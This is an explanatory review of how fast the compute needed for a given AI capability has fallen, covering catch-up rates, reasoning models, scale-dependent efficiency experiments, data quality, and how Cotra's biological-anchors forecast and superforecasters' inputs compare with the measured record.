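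The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate was a 16-fold fall a year, while a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. Allowing for other evidence, he expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

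A critic replied that the high rates came from inefficient starting points. Some developers appear to have made up for weaker methods with large amounts of compute, as xAI may have done with Grok-3 and Meta with Llama 3.1 405B. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the next one to match it looks like a huge advance. When Scher reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the objection explains only part of the result.

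The problem can be much worse over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth as much training compute. Ho and colleagues note that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. When they applied a direct method like Scher's to their own data, they got yearly rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

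Catch-up is also faster because the later developer can learn from the earlier model. An early example of distillation, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. A developer trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to learn from.

Distillation may have little effect on the sixfold estimate. When Ho and colleagues included the distilled models they had left out, the estimated yearly gain fell from sixfold to about fivefold. But developers often don't say whether they used distillation, so the original data may already have included some distilled models. Ho thinks OpenAI's o3, for instance, could have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

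Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast between the frontier and the models below it. The training compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If a model trained with little compute matches an old record, that is therefore weak evidence that the newest record came from better methods.

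### Reasoning training and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored much higher than GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests, although it probably took less than 20% more training compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning would need to match o1, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models.

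On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the estimated gain was equivalent to using about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Other pairs of models and other tests gave compute-equivalent gains from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10. On the capability scale, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, which at the average Llama slope equals a somewhat larger 21-fold increase in compute.

Only some of this gain came from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg compared the two modes. Assuming that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, they found that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed roughly a threefold gain. The longer thinking also increased the model's output by a factor of 10 to 20.

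The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. The average gain on real work could be lower, since most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check.

Uncounted compute is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a single scaling law to pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If a leading developer spent 28% this way and outsiders counted only pretraining, they would understate its compute by a factor of 1.4. At the average Llama slope, the uncounted compute would add 0.06 units, or about five weeks of progress. Reinforcement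 learning must therefore achieve much more per FLOP than pretraining, at least while developers still use little of it.

Few estimates from 2026 try to include these gains. Ho's best guess is that the total training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement, because developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to fit a trend.

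Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. His main source tracks a different quantity, the compute needed to run a model that reaches a set score on GPQA Diamond, which is inferred from the prices of open-weight models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

For METR's time horizon, Tadepalli uses a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues that algorithms account for 46% of the growth and compute for the rest. That agrees with the estimate of half from the capability scale. But it also relies on past models in which compute and methods improved together, so it can't cleanly separate their effects.

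The table converts the yearly efficiency estimates into compute's share of the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, that share is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g). The first row uses the wider range that Ho recalculated with updated data. The table omits Scher's rates because they measure catch-up.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range | Compute's share | Range |
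|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | 59% | 28–80% |
| Capability scale, 2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 | 47% | 29–100% |
| Pooled estimates, October 2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 | 64% | 44–79% |
| Judgement including post-training, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2–50 | 41% | 29–70% |

The central estimates of the share range from 41% to 64%, but the uncertainty is too large to establish whether compute or efficiency contributed more. Ho has doubts about what the higher rates of efficiency gain measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. He finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

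## Experiments on where the efficiency gains came from

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by training new models with old methods and seeing how much more compute they need, instead of inferring it from models that companies happened to build. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for methods introduced between 2012 and 2023, to find out which improvements could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

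### Undoing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared the training compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is a low standard, since a model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%. A transformer reaches that loss with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, about one 300-millionth of GPT-3's training compute.

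| Improvement | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position instead of the original method | 1.44-fold |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09-fold |
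| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying all of these except the optimiser predicts that a modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as an early one. When the researchers put all the older parts back at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the car it was built for. Testing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate how much the parts contribute together.

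The same thing happened when they went back further, to the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can look directly at every earlier token. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, but the 22,000-fold estimate is 290 times larger.

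### A gap that widens with compute

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to each design:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss on this text. A and a are constants for each design, and a larger a means loss falls faster as compute grows. The value of a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Loss falls at nearly the same rate for the two transformers, so the improvements that separate them save a similar share of compute at any scale. It falls more slowly for the LSTM, which gets further behind the transformers as compute grows.

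At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the early transformer's rises as the transformer's compute to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. The ratio therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 29 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP.

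The researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023. (GPT-4's estimated training compute was about 1,600 times higher.) At that scale they account for a 3,360-fold gain:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From that rule to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
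| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The switch to transformers and the correction of the sizing rule both yield larger efficiency gains as compute grows, and together they make up 88% of the total. The 3.7-fold estimate for the sizing rule comes from DeepMind's loss formula with the original, faulty estimates of its constants. The corrected constants give about 2.4-fold. Using them would attribute less of the gain to the sizing rule and more to the transformer, but the total would stay the same because the experiments determine the product of the two gains.

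A 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than a 22,000-fold gain, and averages 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, untested improvements or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

### Progress relative to which method?

Counting training compute and efficiency as separate causes of growth in effective compute makes sense only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale.

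Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with the same method but more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so its yearly growth by that measure is zero. The 63% comes entirely from using more compute with a method that benefits more from it than LSTMs do.

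The same effect would occur if training compute grew as fast as it has for leading models. Suppose a developer switched from LSTMs to early transformers and afterwards changed only its training compute, increasing it fivefold a year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow 1.7-fold a year (5^0.33). If the threefold yearly gain estimated from the 2012–2023 data includes an effect of this size, only about 1.8-fold a year remains for everything else. Compute would then account for 79% of the growth in effective compute instead of 59%.

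Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho and colleagues' rate is mostly an artefact of the switch to transformers. A reader replied that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same year, which should help to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. But size and date are so closely correlated that any separation is imprecise.

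The LSTM comparison is also of little use for understanding recent progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both transformers, so the widening gap with LSTMs can't explain why GPT-5 is better. The gap also doesn't affect the sixfold yearly estimate from the capability scale, which uses Llama transformers as its reference. Scale dependence matters for these models only if some newer improvements also become more valuable as compute grows.

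The advantage of mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale, since it grew with compute in the experiments for *Towards Greater Leverage*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites that study's estimate of a 7-fold efficiency gain over dense models at 10²² FLOP, and another study that found the same pattern but estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either estimate is right, the series of models in the example would also show progress against dense transformers, even though nothing new was discovered after the first model.

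### How far the curves can be extended

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Ho points out for Epoch AI, so the 2023 result extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause very large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The switch to transformers and the change of sizing rule still accounted for most of it. The abstract they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the revised paper.

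*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which allow a rough check at a larger scale. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well at translation as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, 23 times as much. A larger transformer matched a group of older networks that had used about 50 times its compute. Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict an advantage over LSTMs of roughly 80- to 90-fold for the smaller transformer and about twice that for the larger one. The observed gaps are several times smaller, but some shortfall is expected because the competing systems were the strongest of their day, not plain LSTMs.

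The researchers found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap. The choice of LSTM can also matter. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained a redesigned LSTM with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and it reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. This redesign didn't exist in 2012, so the result doesn't contradict the historical comparison, but it does show that the steep penalty comes from a particular old design and doesn't apply to every network that reads text in sequence.

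If much of the measured progress depends on scale, methods should improve more slowly when scale stays fixed. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, tested this using a public competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible. All entrants use the same data and eight H100 chips. Gundlach estimated that efficiency rose 1.6-fold a year. This is almost the same as the 1.58-fold implied by an earlier version of his team's study for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

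The agreement is weaker than it looks. Gundlach spread the competition's roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, but the competition began only in 2024, so this rate assumes that the entries summarize seven years of research. For 2019 to 2023, which both records cover, the competition implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments a 2.9-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some of the winning techniques wouldn't work in larger models and that his team's experiments missed some real improvements.

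### Small tests can mislead in both directions

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether the gain from each improvement depended on scale. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the newer method was less efficient.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
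|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalisation and rotary encoding as independent of compute because they helped at both model sizes, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. They classify the last two methods as dependent on compute because their results improved in the larger model, although neither method beat the baseline. Their table also lists a lower loss for both methods than for the baseline at 110 million parameters, which should have produced gains above 1. The experiment used only two model sizes and short training runs, so it cannot show what would happen in a leading model.

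Developers of those models do report that small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, by contrast, grows with scale. A developer relying on small tests could therefore adopt an improvement that fades at larger scale or overlook one that would become important.

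Compute may affect algorithmic progress through research experiments as well as through the final training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements whose experiments took a significant amount of compute, requirements grew 2.5-fold a year. But researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

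Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each improvement. His totals omit failed attempts and most later tests in larger models, which would show developers whether an improvement's value depended on scale. He also gave each improvement equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the total gain to two improvements. Inventing a method can take little compute even when most of its benefit requires far more.

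### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. Patel and Han tested this for pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The methods ranged from GPT-2's to those of OLMo-2, an open model, and the datasets from 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to a much larger, carefully filtered collection.

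Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data, and the newest methods brought a 3.7-fold gain. When Patel and Han changed both data and methods, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the combined gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

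The result depends partly on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based collection, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test could have favoured different data. Some of the gain may also come from having more text. Gundlach notes that GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times, while later copies of it were usually trained on each text once. He guesses that improving the text without adding more of it accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold gain.

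Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less in larger models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this with experiments that used scarce data and plentiful compute. With enough compute, models trained on an unfiltered web collection outperformed those trained on filtered versions. But better methods may matter more at scale, because some keep large training runs stable or make them fit in memory, benefits that don't show up in small experiments. The 12-to-3.7 ratio could therefore be quite different for a leading model.

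For recent models, though, Ho thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale dependence, because capability rose over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Companies also spend billions of dollars on expert-written examples and practice tasks, which Patel and Han's comparison of public web datasets doesn't cover. None of these experiments includes reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward it, but nobody has measured how the efficiency of reinforcement learning changes with compute.

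### A more decisive experiment

To test directly whether the gap keeps widening, one could train a transformer with 10¹⁹ FLOP and then measure how much compute a well-tuned LSTM needs to match it. Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the gap stopped growing at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁰. A server with eight H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do the larger run in about five days, though an LSTM would probably take longer because it processes tokens in sequence. That run would extend the LSTM record by four orders of magnitude.

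Explaining recent progress would require a broader experiment with transformers. Researchers could train models on every combination of 2019 or 2025 methods with 2019 or 2025 data, at several scales up to at least 10²² FLOP. They would need to tune each combination separately and measure both loss on a fixed text and performance on varied tasks. If the advantage of the 2025 methods and data stayed constant across scales, multiplying compute by efficiency would be a sound measure of progress. If it grew with scale, some of the gains now credited to better algorithms and data would have required larger training runs. Researchers could also give the finished models the same reinforcement learning to test whether its benefit grows with pretraining compute.

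## How the projected growth rates compare with the record

Cotra's forecast of training compute has been close so far, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was probably much too low. The table compares the growth rates she assumed with the actual rates. It also includes the starting values of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's approach by letting AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

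| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's model | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4-fold | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | very slow growth | 1.5-fold since 2023 |
| Length of training runs | part of spending | part of spending | part of spending | 1.4-fold since 2020 |
| Training compute | 5.3-fold | 1.7- to 1.9-fold | about 2-fold | 5-fold since 2020, 1.7-fold since July 2025 |
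| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | about 7-fold | 2.2- to 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold | about 15-fold since 2020 |

The trends for spending, FLOP per dollar and training compute since 2020 come from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. The threefold gain in efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models from 2012 to 2023. The last figure is that gain multiplied by the fivefold growth in training compute.

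Cotra expected training compute to grow 5.3-fold a year up to 2025, and it grew about fivefold. Nearly all of the gap in effective compute therefore comes from algorithmic efficiency, which is also the least certain number in the table. Ho and colleagues' estimate has a wide margin of error, but most other estimates are also well above what Cotra assumed. For example, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a rough estimate of fourfold a year, based on successive versions of the Chinese model family Qwen. Cotra's rate for algorithmic efficiency was probably too low, but nobody knows by exactly how much.

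Training runs have also become longer. Cotra's model already includes this in spending, although Alexander's retrospective says Cotra and Davidson ignored it. Spending in the model means the compute cost of a whole run, and using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Counting longer runs again would give 7.3-fold growth in training compute (3.5 × 1.49 × 1.4), well above the measured fivefold.

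### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

A forecast can have the right growth rate but start from the wrong level, so the next table compares the amounts. It includes Cotra's 2022 revision, which raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold. The records for 2025 and 2026 are xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Quantity | 2020 forecast | With the 2022 revision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
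| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | about $500 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁸ |
| Training compute of the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training compute of the largest run in 2026 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

The 2020 forecast was within about 35% of the estimated training compute in both years, partly because two errors cancelled out. Grok 4 cost about half as much as Cotra expected, but each dollar bought two and a half times as much compute as she expected. Her revised compute forecast was more than seven times too high in both years. She also expected growth to slow sharply after 2025. Growth in the largest known runs has slowed to 1.7-fold a year, but that rate is based on only two models, and the estimates of their compute are uncertain.

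Cotra's earliest spending milestones, $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021, look too high. Outside estimates put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million, and an early estimate for GPT-4 was $50 million in 2022. Cotra thought companies had unpublished runs two to eight times as large as the published ones, which could account for the difference, but outsiders can't check this.

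### Conflicting figures for effective compute

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander cites John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but that update puts expected growth at 2.5-fold and observed growth at about 12-fold.

The table shows how much the choice matters, using the time each rate would take to raise effective compute 100,000-fold.

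| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, according to Crox's update | 2.5-fold | 12.6 |
| Expected, according to Alexander | 3.6-fold | 9.0 |
| Expected by Cotra for 2020–2025 | about 7-fold | 5.9 |
| Observed, according to Alexander | 10.7-fold | 4.9 |
| Observed, according to Crox's update | about 12-fold | 4.6 |
| Observed since 2020, with the current compute trend | about 15-fold | 4.3 |
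| Observed since July 2025, if efficiency still triples | about 5-fold | 7.1 |

Alexander's 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. The 3.6 is probably from Epoch AI's older breakdown of compute growth into more chips (1.7-fold), longer runs (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). Multiplying these rounded factors together and then by three gives 10.7. The breakdown gives a lower total than the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly. Crox used a range of four- to fivefold.

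The expected figure of 3.6 is harder to explain because it matches neither Davidson's starting values nor Cotra's assumptions for either period. Alexander may have repeated the observed growth in training compute by mistake, or averaged over years in which Cotra assumed different rates. Crox's 2.5 matches Davidson's starting values and falls within Cotra's range for the years after 2025, but it is lower than the growth Cotra expected between 2020 and 2025.

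The three growth rates observed since 2020 differ by only about seven months in how long they take to reach a 100,000-fold increase. At the recent, slower rate, that increase would take almost three years longer than at the 15-fold rate.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was low

Cotra's main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition models, implied that efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to 1.3- or 1.4-fold because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for between a quarter and a third of the gap between her rate and threefold, and the rest of the error comes from the study's estimate.

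Alexander attributes the source's low rate to its choice of task. Matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, was easy by 2019, and he thinks researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Harder tasks leave more room for progress. However, a 2022 study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, which means efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year. Much of the difference in rates therefore appeared within image recognition itself.

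Some evidence available in 2020 suggested faster progress. Hernandez and Brown themselves had found shorter halving times for some transformers and reinforcement-learning systems, as a reader pointed out in response to Cotra's 2022 update. Cotra also considered Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) but didn't examine it in detail. A researcher familiar with it told her that it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, which means slower growth, of 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year.

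### Correcting one input at a time

Crox tested two changes to Davidson's model, separately and together. One raised the growth of compute and efficiency to match Epoch AI's trends at the time. The other lowered the compute needed to fully automate the economy, based on a judgement that AI systems in late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
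|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Faster and slower scenarios gave dates from 2026 to 2035, and Crox put the mean at 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures alone bring the date forward only to late 2034. The 2030 date also depends on the lower requirement, which nobody has measured directly.

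Davidson's starting values assumed an especially sharp slowdown, with physical compute growing only about 25% a year once training used a tenth of the world's computing capacity, around 2029. Crox's central scenario has a gentler decline, from fourfold growth a year to 2.5-fold by 2029. The largest known training runs have already fallen below this projection, so Crox's update may now overstate future compute.

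Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's own model is harder, because she capped the total gain. Better methods could reduce the compute requirement from its 2020 level by at most a hundredfold for the short-horizon anchor and a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. If efficiency tripled each year, it would have reached the first limit in 2024 and the second in 2026.

The next table estimates when each anchor's median requirement becomes affordable. It keeps Cotra's projections for spending and hardware, and assumes that algorithmic progress stops when it reaches her limits.

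| Anchor | Cotra's rates and limits | Threefold growth, with her limits | Threefold growth, without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³¹ FLOP | 2036 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | mid-2040s or later | mid-2040s or later | 2032 |

If the limits stay in place, the faster rate hardly changes either date. On Cotra's own assumptions, the medium-horizon anchor already reaches its limit by 2040, before the compute becomes affordable, so reaching it sooner doesn't bring the date forward. When Hadshar put other forecasters' estimates into the model, she also found that changing the halving time for algorithmic progress made little difference to the results.

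A date near 2030 therefore requires a higher rate and much higher limits. In the last column, methods would be more than 500,000 times as efficient by 2032 as in 2020. That assumes the threefold rate continues for more than a decade, but experiments suggest that some of the measured gains appear only when compute also grows.

### What the tournament forecasters expected

The superforecasters' estimates, which moved the median of Cotra's biological-anchors model to about 2090, came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. About 30 superforecasters answered each question relevant to the model.

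The table gives 90% intervals around the superforecasters' median estimates. Halving and doubling times are averages calculated from forecasts for several years.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 ($10–70 million) | about $500 million in 2025 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years after 2025 | 8.4 years (6.7–11.2) | about 7 months |
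| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6–7.5) | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Halving time of compute needs | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5–3.4) | about 8 months |

The tournament forecasters greatly underestimated spending. If the cost of the largest training run doubled every 8.4 years, as they projected, it would reach about $300 million in 2050, less than Grok 4 probably cost in 2025. If the $50 million estimate of GPT-4's cost is right, GPT-4 passed their 2024 figure during the year of the tournament. According to Hadshar, many forecasters started from the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company might eventually pay. The question counted unreleased models, but the forecasters' explanations didn't mention them.

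The superforecasters came closer than Cotra to the recorded rate of algorithmic progress, with forecasts that implied a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. But their question covered only image recognition up to 2030, so this isn't strong evidence that they understood the broader trend better.

Hadshar's comparison of FLOP per dollar gives a different impression of the forecasters' accuracy. She reports that the best available estimate had exceeded the superforecasters' interval by 2023, but that estimate was for a chip's best possible performance per dollar. For 2024, the superforecasters expected 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with an interval of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Grok 4's estimated cost and compute imply about 10¹⁸, which is inside that interval, partly because real training runs achieve much less than a chip's peak speed.

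With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model puts the chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable at 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Their most favourable inputs raise the 2050 figure to 32%, still below the 46% from Cotra's own inputs. Most of the difference comes from spending and hardware prices, the two trends on which the superforecasters have done worse.

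The superforecasters' own views differed from these outputs. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. They also gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, yet *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. The milestones were defined differently, but Hadshar also found inconsistent answers to similar questions.

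### The dispute over the method

Alexander considers the biological-anchors model mostly sound. He thinks Cotra correctly expected progress to come from large increases in compute and smooth improvements in efficiency, but got the date wrong because she estimated one parameter badly. The record supports him on compute. It gives less support to his explanation of the date, because getting a forecast near 2030 also means assuming a lower compute requirement or higher limits on algorithmic progress.

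Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had objected to the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that timelines would be short whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly, because researchers would look for something better if it didn't. Alexander agrees that this reasoning implied an earlier date than Cotra's, but says deep learning succeeded before any replacement arrived.

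A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong disputes this last point. It describes reasoning models as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, since GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations had needed. But the estimated gain from reasoning models in 2024 was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute. Davidson assumed that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years. The one-off gain from reasoning models can therefore explain part of the acceleration in 2024, but it is too small to explain why a forecast was 20 years too late.

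The reply's stronger argument is about how Cotra combined her estimates. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well if each is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel. It fails if one guess has no real connection to the quantity it is supposed to estimate, and averaging that guess with others doesn't make it informative. The reply's example is the evolution anchor. Most of that anchor's computation comes from nematodes, and there is little reason to think the computation in their neurons is related to how much compute a developer needs.

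Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the date. This shows that the nematode calculation did little harm to the median, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, kept Cotra's other inputs but used a compute requirement he found more reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. The model can therefore produce that date without any correction to algorithmic progress.

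Other critics had identified the weak inputs earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mainly reflected an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that the algorithmic estimate rested on little research. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted that Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute requirement, yet her estimate of it still spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Karnofsky, who defended the model, also considered it less reliable because of its many assumptions.

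Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth of hardware and algorithms instead of ranges that could change over time. He also expected faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. His criticism helps explain why the model gave so little probability to early dates. Cotra varied the inputs herself, but the earliest median she considered plausible was still 2040.

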